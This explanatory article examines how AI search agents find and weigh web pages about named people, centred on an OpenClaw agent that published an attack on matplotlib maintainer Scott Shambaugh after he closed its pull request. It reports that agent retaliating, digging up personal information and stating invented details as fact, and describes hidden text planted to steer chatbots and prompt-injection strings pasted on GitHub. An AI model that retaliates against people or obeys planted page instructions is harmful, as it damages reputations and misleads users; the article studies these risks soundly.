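# How AI search agents treat content written by other AI agents, and what that means for people's reputations

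## How a search agent turns web pages into a judgement

A search agent is a language model that searches the web, reads the results and uses them to write an answer or recommendation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all do this when a question calls for facts they may not have. Language models wrote some of the pages they read, including some about named people. An employer, for example, can therefore act on one AI's summary of what another AI wrote about a person without seeing the original page. After an AI agent published an attack on the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026, he asked, in a passage that PC Gamer quoted, whether an HR department's ChatGPT would "find the post, sympathize with a fellow AI" and report against him. Besides the agent's sympathy, the outcome would depend on whether the post turns up in a search, whether the agent reads it and whether the employer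 cares.

### One query, step by step

Suppose a recruiter asks a search agent, "Is there any reason not to hire Dana Reyes, a software engineer in Leeds?" In this invented example, the only hostile page about Reyes is a blog post in which an AI agent accuses her of taking credit for a colleague's work.

*Agentic-R* (2026), a paper on training retrieval for search agents, describes the basic loop. The model reasons about what information is missing, writes a query, receives passages of text, and repeats this until it judges that it has enough to answer. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes what each query returns as a ranked list of results. Each result has a web address, a title, a snippet (the line or two that a search engine shows under the title) and, when available, the text of the page, but no field for the author.

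The agent first has to decide whether to search at all. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current information or on particular people and organisations whose circumstances might have changed, and answers from memory on settled facts. Google describes a similar decision for Gemini. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), an audit of commercial systems of that time, found that they skipped the web search for 15.6% of answers even though search was switched on. An agent that skips the search can't repeat the blog post about Reyes, though it may still make something up.

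If the agent does search, it usually writes its own queries, and their wording strongly affects what it finds. A search for "Dana Reyes software engineer Leeds" will tend to return her work history, while "Dana Reyes misconduct" targets the accusation. The recruiter's phrase "any reason not to hire" is already closer to the second. Microsoft also offers a simpler mode, without reasoning, in which the model passes the user's words straight to the search tool and relies on the top-ranked sources. In either mode, the agent has no information at this stage about who wrote the pages.

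The query then goes to a retriever, the component that scores and ranks pages before the language model reads them. For open-web questions this is typically a search engine, but the pages that reach an agent are not simply the ones a person would see. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, compared Google's ordinary results with five AI search systems. Of the websites that Google's AI Overviews drew on, 53% were missing from the ordinary top ten and 27% from the top hundred. An obscure blog that no recruiter would scroll down to can therefore still reach an agent. It may also reach one recruiter's agent and not another's: when the researchers repeated their queries about two months later, the two sets of pages behind AI Overviews overlapped by only 18%, against 45% for ordinary search. (Those were general queries on politics,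 shopping, science and the like, and the systems date from 2025.)

At this point, Claude sees a page's address, title, date of last update and content, according to Anthropic. If the address belongs to a newspaper, the agent can infer something about editing standards. It can learn almost nothing from a personal blog's address, including whether a person or a program runs the blog.

A search agent may never open a page that appears in its search results. OpenAI treats searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) measured how often two openly downloadable models, Nemotron and Qwen3.5, opened the pages they needed from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each search listed five results, with titles and 500-character previews. With the results unaltered, Nemotron opened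 a page with the decisive evidence in 19% of episodes, or 8% when the conversation already contained a wrong answer. When the researchers forced a page containing the answer to the top of the first list, those figures rose to 38% and 46%. The equivalent figures for Qwen3.5 were 40% and 36%. Even in first place, the page the agent needed went unopened more often than not. The study used only 25 or 26 questions per model, and both models are fairly small compared with those behind ChatGPT or Claude, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to a recruiter's chatbot.

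With newer versions of Claude's search tool, the model can also write and run code to filter the results before they enter its context, which is the text it works from. Code that kept only passages matching "Reyes" and "misconduct" would keep the accusation and might discard ten years of employment history.

The agent then reads the results, but it may get only a snippet of a page. In the store of real search results that Chen and colleagues built for their experiments, about 30% of ordinary results offered only snippet-level content because paywalls and anti-scraping measures blocked the rest. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that his blog blocks AI agents from scraping it, and that he had tried to switch this off but couldn't work out how. If Reyes posted her rebuttal on a site like that, an agent could read the full accusation without being able to read her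 defence.

The agent has its best chance of learning who wrote a page when it reads the full text. The page may have a byline or a note that an AI runs the site, but the agent sees these only if the software that extracts the text keeps them. Otherwise it can only judge by style, which is poor evidence because people use language models to polish their own writing, and a model can write scruffily on request.

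Next the agent has to reconcile pages that disagree. Kirsten and colleagues looked at questions that allow only a yes, a no or a mixed answer. All ten top results in ordinary search agreed on only 16% of these questions, so a person scanning the list would usually notice a disagreement. The AI systems combined the conflicting views into one piece of text, which was a plain yes in 55% of cases, a plain no in 19% and mixed in 26%. When asked again five minutes later, the systems changed their answer on 9% to 27% of questions, depending on the system, even with the randomness setting at zero on those that had one. A single screenshot of a chatbot repeating the post about Reyes, or ignoring it, is therefore weak evidence of what that chatbot generally does.

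The recruiter's wording can also affect the answer. Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages containing the right answer and varied what the conversation had already claimed. With no prior claim, Nemotron answered 73.2% of questions correctly. That fell to 57.2% when an earlier assistant turn had confidently stated a wrong answer, and to 40.3% when the user insisted on the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. Under the same insistence, gpt-oss dropped from 94.9% to 82.4%, though it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user. The other two models lost less than four points. So "I hear Reyes steals credit, please confirm" might hurt her with some models and make little difference with others, regardless of who wrote the blog post.

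Last, the agent writes its verdict. Chen and colleagues call it *endorsement* when an agent turns retrieved content into a claim, recommendation or action for the user to trust. An agent that writes "Reyes has a history of taking credit for others' work" endorses the claim, while one that writes "A blog post accuses Reyes of taking credit for a colleague's work" only reports it. The recruiter may get a link, but OpenAI notes that a model often consults more pages than it cites, and a Claude citation includes only an address, a title and at most 150 characters of quoted text. The recruiter would have to open the post to find out that an AI wrote it.

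### Four explanations for a favourable reading

An agent could give the AI's post accusing Reyes more credit than it deserves for several reasons. It might judge the post more kindly because it believes another AI wrote it, which Shambaugh called sympathy. It might have a style preference, favouring the way machine-written text reads without any belief about who wrote it. Or it might simply fail to check the accusation before repeating it, in which case a human's lie would have been just as effective. An agent could also show distrust, giving the post less weight because it learns that an AI wrote it.

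These are easy to confuse in a single anecdote and fairly easy to separate in an experiment that changes one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Add the label "written by an AI" to a fixed text | Have a model reword a person's text, with no label | Plant the same false claim in a person's text and an AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | Agent believes it more | No change, unless the agent guesses the author | Agent repeats the AI's version more, if it knows or guesses the author |
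| Style preference | No change | Agent believes it more | Agent repeats the machine-worded version more, label or no label |
| Failure to check | No change | No change | Agent repeats both equally and runs no confirming search |
| Distrust | Agent believes it less | No change, unless the agent guesses the author | Agent repeats the AI's version less, if it knows or guesses the author |

The label test is the cleanest because the text stays the same. Rewording is harder to interpret, because a model asked to rewrite a rambling complaint may also tidy the argument or add a detail, and the agent could then be responding to better content. Also, an agent that recognises machine prose and favours machine authors will produce the same result as one that just likes the prose. Falsely labelling the machine's text "written by a person" can help separate these explanations. A preference for the style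 should remain, whereas favouritism towards machine authors should weaken if the agent believes the label.

An average across models can hide opposing biases. If half the models tested favour AI authors and half disfavour them equally, the mean effect is zero. Researchers have also reported self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text from itself or its own family. In any test where the same company's model wrote and judged the texts, self-preference would look like a general preference for AI writing.

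Sympathy is initially a less likely explanation than style preference or failure to check, because only sympathy requires the agent to have a belief about the author, and search results rarely give it enough information to form one.

### Perplexity, a measure of predictable text

To study style preference, researchers need something more definite than "it sounds like a chatbot". One common measure is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a given language model. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens:

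perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

To calculate perplexity, we take the logarithm of each token's probability, average the logarithms, flip the sign and exponentiate. For example, if a model assigns the three tokens in "She rejected it" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −2.079. Their average is −1.386, so the perplexity is exp(1.386), or 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four options at each step. Replacing "it" with "Tuesdays", at a probability of 0.001, raises the perplexity to 20.

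Language models tend to write with tokens they consider likely, so their text often has low perplexity, at least when measured by the same model or a similar one. But low perplexity doesn't prove that a model wrote the text, since a person's cover letter full of stock phrases will score low too. A page's perplexity also varies with how it is measured. According to *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the way a model splits text into tokens directly affects the figure. In the guide's worked example, the old GPT-2 model scores the same test text at 19.44 or 16.44, depending only on how much preceding text it is given for each prediction.

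Perplexity can serve as a control. If an agent generally prefers machine-written pages to human-written ones, but not when the pages have equal perplexity, then predictability probably explains the preference.

### Why ranking can matter more than sympathy

For the post to cost Reyes the job, four things have to happen in sequence. The search has to find it, the agent has to read it (if only as a snippet), the agent has to believe it, and the belief has to be decisive for the employer. Give each a probability, on condition that the previous ones have happened, and multiply. The numbers here are invented for illustration:

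found 0.6 × read 0.5 × believed 0.3 × decisive 0.5 = 0.045

In a thousand such cases, the applicant would lose the job because of the post in 45. If the agent is sympathetic to AI authors, so that "believed" rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the product becomes 0.06, or 60 cases. If the agent has no such sympathy but the retriever favours the post, so that "found" rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the product becomes 0.0675, or between 67 and 68 cases. Sympathy would have to raise "believed" to 0.45 to have the same effect.

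Because the factors are multiplied, the total depends on the proportional change in each, which was a third in one case and a half in the other. With different starting points, the order could reverse. "Found" can't go above 1, so better ranking can raise the total to at most 0.075, while an agent that believed everything it read would raise it to 0.15. The arithmetic therefore doesn't show that ranking is the bigger danger in practice, only that an agent with no sympathy for other AIs could still do Reyes more harm than a sympathetic one.

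The multiplication also simplifies how real systems behave. When Pagadala and colleagues raised the number of results per search from five to 20, the share of answer-bearing pages that the searches found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but the share of episodes in which the agents opened one did not measurably change. A gain at "found" can therefore be lost at "read". Chen and colleagues found that a fabricated page's position in the results made little difference to whether agents endorsed its claim, so for some agents "found" may depend mostly on appearing in the results and much less on ranking first. The product also covers only one page. If a second site repeated the accusation against Reyes, "found" and "believed" could rise together.

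## The AI agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Shambaugh is a software engineer in Denver and a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, the standard library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into a project's code. By early 2026, matplotlib's maintainers, like those of many other open-source projects, were struggling with a surge of poor contributions made with AI tools. They adopted a rule that any new code needs a human behind it who can show they understand the change.

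### The pull request and the post

On or about 10 February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request (a proposed code change) to matplotlib. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give a language model a personality and leave it to act on the internet from their own computers. OpenClaw had come out about two weeks earlier. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the agent was responding to an issue labelled "Good first issue", which described a minor performance improvement.

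Shambaugh had written up that issue himself. Making the change would have taken him less time than describing and benchmarking it did, Shambaugh explained, but the maintainers set such tasks aside so that new programmers can learn how the project works. That effort is wasted on an agent. He closed the request and thought of it as routine. (The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted it from a person either. That wasn't his reason at the time.)

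The next morning he found a reply from the agent with a link to its blog. The post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", ran to about 1,100 words. The agent had gone through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and had searched the internet for personal information about him. It claimed that he had closed the request because an AI that could optimise code made him fear for his value, that he had hidden comments from other bots, and that he was protecting "his little fiefdom". It called this discrimination. According to Shambaugh, it also presented invented details as fact. In a second post the same day, the agent listed its lessons, including "Research is weaponizable".

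The agent published an apology within about two days. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reported that the agent nevertheless kept submitting code to other projects. The attack stayed online after the apology, on a separate page, so a search could return the attack without the apology.

### The operator and the agent's instructions

The person who set up the agent came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched it between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

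The operator had told the agent to schedule its own reminders, check GitHub (the site that hosts matplotlib's code) for mentions of itself, look for projects to work on and blog often about its work. The blog was meant to let the operator follow the agent's activity without getting messages from it. When the agent did report a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". By this account, the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication, and responded to the complaints afterwards with one instruction, "you should act more professional". The statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which appear to be missing a "not" because they come between two denials.

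OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a plain text file called SOUL.md, and the operator shared this one. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech, and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". It also included instructions not to leak private information or be "an asshole", but nothing about retaliating against people who reject code. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to behave badly usually takes jailbreaking, meaning prompts designed to get around its safety training, and he saw no sign of that here.

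The file also contained an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. The operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added or changed, so the agent may have written part of its own combative personality.

### How far a human steered it

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack or expected and approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an autonomous agent wrote the post or prompted it in an ordinary chat session.

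Shambaugh's best evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub. With a reader's help, he assembled a log showing activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours in. The agent researched and wrote two posts of around 1,000 words faster than a person could have. Its prose had the usual marks of machine writing, such as bold phrases, dashes and short leading questions, while the operator's statement rambled, had spelling mistakes and used a different apostrophe character. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll.

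This is strong evidence against a human having written the attack, but much weaker evidence against an operator having sent one angry message at the right moment. In an interview with Weiss (2026) for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh acknowledged that the attack took up only an hour or two of the 59 hours, and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time. He still found the operator's hands-off account "more probable than not".

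The evidence on that narrower point comes mostly from the operator and the agent. The operator is anonymous, has an obvious reason to play down their part, and released no logs of their messages. They could have made up the SOUL.md file. The agent wrote on GitHub that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers only after the incident, but it also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that guidance, and Shambaugh didn't trust the comment much. Money was also a possible motive, since somebody launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story going viral, though Shambaugh thought opportunists had more likely created it.

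Some reporters were more sceptical than he was. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, published before the operator's statement, concluded that there was "no way of knowing" whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person posing as one. This caution was justified because Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had gone viral with OpenClaw, turned out to contain a lot of human activity passing as AI behaviour. Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* (2026) went further and described a coder who "had his AI agent create an entire smear campaign", but gave no evidence that he had ordered it.

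Readers of Shambaugh's blog raised better objections. One thought the attack differed too much in tone and concerns from the agent's other posts. Another responded to his remark that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece through their own websites. This reader pointed out that an operator wouldn't have had to ask for a hit piece, only for an emotional response to discrimination.

The evidence that a program wrote the post is strong, and the evidence that nobody prompted it to is decent but relies on accounts from people and software that there is little reason to trust. Whether someone prompted the program makes little difference to how a search agent later reads the post, because the text is the same either way. It matters more for predicting how often such posts will appear. If the operator is telling the truth, a person can become a target even when nobody wishes them harm.

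### Would an employer's chatbot find the post?

In his first post, Shambaugh imagined that a person who googled him would be confused by the attack, but he hoped they would ask him about it or click through to GitHub. He was less sure how an AI would respond. "When HR at my next job asks ChatGPT to review my application," he wrote, would it "find the post, sympathize with a fellow AI," and tell them that he was "a prejudiced hypocrite"? The evidence is different for each of the three things he imagined ChatGPT doing.

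There is some direct evidence that the post was easy to find. In WTOP's *Are you ready for AI to defame you online* (2026), Shambaugh recalled that it was on the first page of Google results for his name a day after the attack. Nobody appears to have recorded the results page, but his account is plausible because the agent had put his full name in the post's title. However, Shambaugh also published his own account the day after the attack, with a link to the post, and the attention he drew may have helped it rank higher.

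Ranking on Google's first page doesn't necessarily mean reaching ChatGPT, either. Kirsten and colleagues found that AI search systems often draw on pages outside the top ten ordinary search results. An agent's query would probably also include more than a name. The search Shambaugh described was close to the best case for the attack, and a recruiter's agent looking for his work history might have received different results.

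### An open attack and a blocked reply

The attack was on a public website, but his reply was on his own blog, behind the scraper block. An agent that followed links to both could therefore have received the 1,100-word attack and none of the reply. Its only information about his defence would have been the title and snippet in the search results, plus whatever other sites had repeated.

This asymmetry comes from the blocking of scrapers, not from any bias in the agent or the quality of either text. Many people block scrapers, or their blogging service does it for them, without considering that they might one day need to defend themselves. Someone who publishes an attack wants it read and has no reason to block scrapers.

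The harm to Shambaugh was probably small. The title of his reply, "An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me", would give an agent the gist even if it couldn't open the page. News sites also quoted him at length, so an agent that could open those would get his side. Someone whose reply had a vaguer title and no press coverage would be worse off.

The attack itself may have become unreadable to some agents. Under his third post, two commenters explained that people had been pasting a string of text all over MJ Rathbun's GitHub pages because it makes Anthropic's Claude refuse to continue. One of them also reported many attempts at prompt injection, which is planting instructions in a page in the hope that an AI reading it will obey them. An agent running on Claude might therefore have been unable to read either the accusation or the reply, while an agent running on another model could still read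 the accusation.

### Would it sympathise?

Search results rarely show who wrote a page, but a search agent that read this post would know it was supposed to be the work of another AI. MJ Rathbun wrote in the first person about having its request closed because AI agents weren't welcome, and its website identified it as an AI. The search agent could therefore have sympathized with MJ Rathbun.

It's unclear whether this would occur, and the evidence Shambaugh gives is about people. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen across the internet sided with the agent. He didn't publish a count, and the comments he happened to see about himself aren't a representative sample. Some of them may not have been written by people. His more useful observation is that commenters generally took the agent's side where someone had linked directly to its blog, but not where they had read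 his account or the full GitHub thread.

That pattern suggests that people believed whichever version they had read. Shambaugh gave a similar explanation, saying that the attack was well written and emotionally compelling, and that checking every claim one reads is an impossible amount of work. Readers failed to check the claims, and the persuasive writing made this worse. That gives no reason to think they were kinder to the author for being an AI. Search agents that can't read the blocked blog could also believe the attack, since they would be in the same position as the commenters who had seen only that version.

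By contrast, one comment under Shambaugh's second post supports him throughout. It was purportedly written by Ember, an OpenClaw agent, and posted by its human. This is weak evidence, because Ember was replying on Shambaugh's blog with his version in front of it, and we can't tell how much its human contributed. But there is no stronger evidence in this case that an AI would side with MJ Rathbun. We would need a label test to find out whether an AI byline matters.

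By the time Shambaugh spoke to WTOP, his scenario no longer involved a chatbot sympathizing with another AI. In that version, ChatGPT goes online, finds the post and advises HR to pass on "a controversial guy". This is easier to believe, because a chatbot can find a controversy without caring about other AIs. After worldwide coverage, it would even be accurate to say there had been a controversy, and a cautious employer might not read any further.

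### Would the verdict go against him?

Shambaugh doesn't describe any employer turning him down over the post. Employers do use software to screen applicants, but there is no documented case of an automated rejection based on this post.

Shambaugh himself ran the closest thing to a test. He wrote that he had been asking different chatbots to research his situation, and that their safety filters often cut off the chat immediately. He thought this was because the subject was sensitive. The commenters who knew about the planted refusal string thought it was the more likely cause, at least for Claude. If they're right, we learn more from the refusals about what people had pasted on GitHub than about how chatbots treat accusations by other AIs. Either way, the chats that were cut off don't show what the chatbots would have concluded about him. "Often" implies that some chats did finish, but he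 gave no transcripts or numbers and didn't report what those chatbots concluded.

What a careful agent should conclude is also less obvious than it seems. If it checked the post against the GitHub thread, it would find that Shambaugh had closed the request on the grounds that the contributor was an AI agent, as the post said. In February Shambaugh called the post defamatory. By March he told Weiss that he didn't consider it libellous, because the untrue parts weren't seriously damaging and some of the damaging parts were technically true but "would only be bad if the author was a person". To conclude that he is a "prejudiced hypocrite", an agent has to decide whether turning away a program is a form of prejudice, which fact-checking can't settle. If sympathy for AI authors has any effect in this case, it would most likely be on that decision.

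Testing chatbots on Shambaugh's name now would be of limited use, because much of what has been written about him since describes the post as an attack by an AI. That is partly because he was unusually prepared. He knew at once that the author was a program, understood how such agents work, and spent hours that day drafting a reply to get his version out early. "That has thankfully worked, for now," he wrote, adding that the next thousand people wouldn't be ready.

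### The invented quotations in Ars Technica

Two days after the attack, an AI error about Shambaugh did get into the press, though by a different route. On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the incident containing quotations he had never written, which it attributed to his blog. In one, he supposedly warned that false content "can become part of a persistent public record". 404 Media identified another fabricated quotation, about the blurring line between human intent and machine output.

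Ars Technica pulled the article later that day. On the Sunday, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher acknowledged in an *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations. He called this "a serious failure of our standards" and wrote that a review of recent work had found no other cases. He also apologized to Shambaugh.

Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who co-wrote the article, explained what had happened. In a statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he said he had been working from bed with a fever and had tried to extract exact passages from his sources with an experimental tool based on Anthropic's Claude Code. When the tool failed, he said, he asked ChatGPT why, and during that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words that he mistook for the originals. He insisted that people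 had written the text of the article. He lost his job by the end of the month.

The blog's scraper block may have played a part. Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot couldn't open his page and made up plausible quotations instead, and Techdirt reported that code on his site had blocked the first tool. Edwards gave no cause for the failure in the statement Harrison Dupré quotes, and his word "paraphrased" suggests that ChatGPT had at least some of the text to work from. If Shambaugh guessed right, a chatbot that couldn't read his writing invented quotations and a news site printed them under his name, which made the asymmetry worse than a missing reply would have.

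Shambaugh saw this as a good example of what he had warned about the day before, with a second AI reinterpreting the story and producing false information about him. It is a good example of AI error spreading through a trusted outlet, but it doesn't show one AI siding with another. The invented quotations made him sound thoughtful, and they appeared under a headline that called the agent's post a hit piece. There's no sign that ChatGPT had been weighing his word against MJ Rathbun's. The mistake reached readers because nobody compared the quotations with their supposed source page, which would have taken a few minutes.

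Shambaugh considered the aftermath of this mistake an example of the system working, since there was an editor to complain to, a reporter who took responsibility and a public retraction. But there was nobody to hold to account for the agent's post. He told Weiss that to identify the operator, someone would have to subpoena GitHub, trace the account to an email address and then subpoena the email provider.

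Some people had already taken the retraction to mean that the story of the attack was false, so Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the article's full text and state exactly what had been wrong with it. A search agent that found the retraction notice without an explanation of the errors could draw the same conclusion.

### Other named targets

Shambaugh knew of no earlier case in which an AI agent outside a laboratory had tried to get its way by attacking someone's reputation. He expected more, partly because agents let one person target many more people. He argued that someone with a hundred agents could reach thousands, whereas a person acting alone could once ruin only a few lives at a time. It is hard to establish how many cases there have been since. Matias (2026) later asked on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. He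 expected both accidental and deliberate cases to become more common, but linked only to Shambaugh's.

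## Three tests of what chatbots repeat about named people

Shambaugh asked several chatbots about himself but published none of their answers. Three news organisations have run similar tests and published the results. Kevin Roose of the New York Times wrote about his own reputation with chatbots in August 2024, the Guardian tested ChatGPT's sources in January 2026, and Thomas Germain of the BBC planted a false claim about himself in February 2026. The tests were informal, but they used real people's names, live web pages and products a recruiter might use.

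### Kevin Roose's bad reputation

In early 2023, Roose spent two hours talking to the chatbot Microsoft had just built into its Bing search engine. It called itself Sydney, described fantasies about hacking and spreading misinformation, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. His article about the conversation went viral, and Microsoft soon severely restricted the chatbot.

*AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025), a philosophy paper, reports that friends and readers then began sending Roose screenshots of other chatbots that seemed hostile to him, including some that ran on models with no connection to Bing. Asked something like "How do you feel about Kevin Roose?", a chatbot typically listed facts about his career and then turned to his faults. Google's Gemini wrote that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". Meta's Llama 3 wrote several paragraphs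 accusing him of manipulating Sydney and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose."

In The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), Roose said he thought AI companies had scraped the many stories about Sydney and used them to train later models, which learned to connect his name with a chatbot's downfall. AI researchers he spoke to, including some who had worked on Bing, found this plausible. One researcher, Mark Riedl, told him that chatbots are "highly suggestible" and can memorise text that someone puts on the internet.

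Roose then set out to improve the answers. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* reports that experts advised him to get favourable information onto websites that chatbots often use as sources. He also added text to his own website, invisible to human visitors, that instructed AI models to portray him well. Within days, chatbots were praising him and leaving out the negative coverage unless asked about it. Roose said he couldn't rule out a coincidence.

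The hidden text also included the deliberately absurd claim that Roose had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT mentioned the prize but called it humorous and untrue. It could hardly have found the claim anywhere else, so its answer is good evidence that it had read the hidden text, but not that the text caused the praise.

A company doesn't normally retrain its model within days of someone editing a personal website, so if Roose's efforts did cause such a fast change, they probably worked through pages that the chatbots looked up when someone asked about him. A few recent pages were apparently enough to outweigh whatever the models had learned about him in training. The Decoder reports no later check, so we don't know how long the praise lasted.

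### Grudge or association?

Roose wrote that the chatbots "saw me as a threat". If that were literally true, it would be close to what Shambaugh feared, which was that one AI would hold a grudge against a person for what he had done to another AI.

Krueger and Osler think the word "gossip" fits, although they don't believe that chatbots are conscious or have motives. By their definition, gossip is about someone absent, goes beyond common knowledge and usually accuses that person of breaking some norm. Llama 3's answer meets all three conditions. Krueger and Osler also argue that chatbots gossip to one another when one's output ends up in another's training data, which they call "feral" gossip. A person may object to an outlandish rumour about a colleague, but nobody is there to object when chatbots pass one along, so it can get worse each time.

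This describes Roose's case only if the criticism started with chatbots. Krueger and Osler say that it did "as far as we know", because people weren't accusing Roose of sensationalism or of manipulating Sydney. They don't describe searching for such accusations, and it would be surprising if there were none, because a viral article about a reporter who drew strange confessions out of a chatbot is likely to make people complain that the reporter provoked it. They also don't identify any chatbot's text that reached another model's training data. The best candidate would be Sydney's side of the original conversation, which Roose and others quoted. A later model could have picked up hostile phrases from those quotations without any loyalty to Sydney.

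The web developer Baldur Bjarnason took the opposite view in *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end*. He called it a category error to treat a language model as a thinking entity. He argued that when one "says" it hates Kevin Roose, this only means that hating Roose is the most common response to his name on the internet. This goes too far as well. Bjarnason didn't count what people had written about Roose, and a chatbot's answer also depends on how its developer trained it to behave and how the user words the question. A weaker claim would have been enough for his argument, which is that if articles keep putting a name next to words like "manipulated" and "shut down", a model will learn to put them together.

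The case of Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, is a reason to prefer association as the explanation. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot wrongly accused him of crimes he had spent years covering. His name appeared beside descriptions of crimes because he wrote about them, and the model seems to have confused the reporter with the accused. Association can therefore explain his treatment as well as Roose's. A grudge can't explain his, because he hadn't brought down a chatbot.

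A proper test would compare people who had received equally harsh coverage, only some of whom had got an AI restricted or shut down. If chatbots were harsher about the people who had, a grudge would start to look plausible. The test would also need a neutral question such as "Who is Kevin Roose?", because asking a chatbot how it feels about someone prompts it to express a feeling. It would also need to include every answer, because the screenshots Roose received came from people who had noticed something odd, and people rarely share bland answers.

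The result could still do harm. Krueger and Osler point out that if Roose hadn't written about it, an employer who consulted a chatbot might have hesitated to hire him without his ever knowing why. Losing a job because of a word association harms an applicant as much as losing it because of a grudge. But the answers came from models of 2024 and earlier, which their developers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of what a chatbot would write about Roose now.

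### The hot-dog champion

Germain's test was simpler and easier to trace. In his BBC article, which eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) quotes at length, he said he spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". The page claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters and ranked them by their results at the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which doesn't exist. It put Germain first. The other names belonged to invented reporters and to real ones who had given permission.

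He reported that less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above its search results) were all repeating the ranking. Sometimes they noted that it might be a joke. Germain then edited the page to say it wasn't satire, and for a while the answers seemed to treat it more seriously. A page's claim to be serious should count for very little, since a hoaxer can make it as easily as anyone else.

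Claude didn't repeat the claim, and Germain concluded that it wasn't fooled. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* suggested that Claude was either more discerning or just slower to pick the page up. A chatbot that hasn't retrieved a page hasn't shown any judgement about it. It would also help to know how many times Germain asked, because a few good answers in a row are compatible with quite a high rate of failure. If Claude repeated the claim 45% of the time, it would still give five good answers in a row about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

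Germain had chosen a subject that nobody else had written about. Gizmodo noted that Google's data on searches for it was a flat line. Any search on the topic would lead to his page, so of the four steps between a post and a lost job (found, read, believed and decisive), the first had a probability close to 1. The test therefore mostly shows what a system does when it has only one source.

There were still reasons to doubt the claim. The page was on the personal site of the man it ranked first, and it relied on a championship mentioned nowhere else online. The systems that repeated the claim either didn't search for the championship or ignored the lack of confirmation. They failed to check the claim properly, and favoritism toward AI-written content can hardly explain that, since Germain says he wrote the page himself.

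Dana Reyes, the invented job applicant accused of taking credit for a colleague's work, would be in a similar position. Her employment history might be on a dozen pages, but if a recruiter asks whether she has ever done this, only the hostile blog post addresses the question. Colleagues don't publish articles confirming that she didn't. So even someone with a long and respectable record can have very little published about the particular point an accuser chooses.

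Germain made a silly boast about himself, but her case involves an accusation against a private person, which a chatbot may handle more cautiously. His result therefore doesn't measure how readily chatbots repeat accusations.

### How long the claim lasted

Gizmodo and eDiscovery Today both asked the question again after Germain's article came out, the latter by 23 February. The answers had changed:

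| System | Within a day, according to Germain | When others asked later |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews | Repeated the claim | Said no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating (Gizmodo) |
| Gemini app | Repeated the claim | Mentioned the page but called it satirical (eDiscovery Today) |
| ChatGPT | Repeated the claim | Offered a joking list of other journalists (both); called the claim fake when pressed (Gizmodo) |
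| Claude | Didn't repeat it | Neither reported asking |

It isn't clear what caused this apparent quick recovery. The companies may have corrected this particular answer, or the chatbots may have had newer sources to draw on, since by then a BBC article and several others explained that the championship was invented. Google's AI Overview referred to a "misinformation case" when Gizmodo pressed it, and ChatGPT linked to follow-up coverage as well as the original page, so both had evidently used the debunking. Most people who find a false claim about themselves online can't count on such coverage to debunk it.

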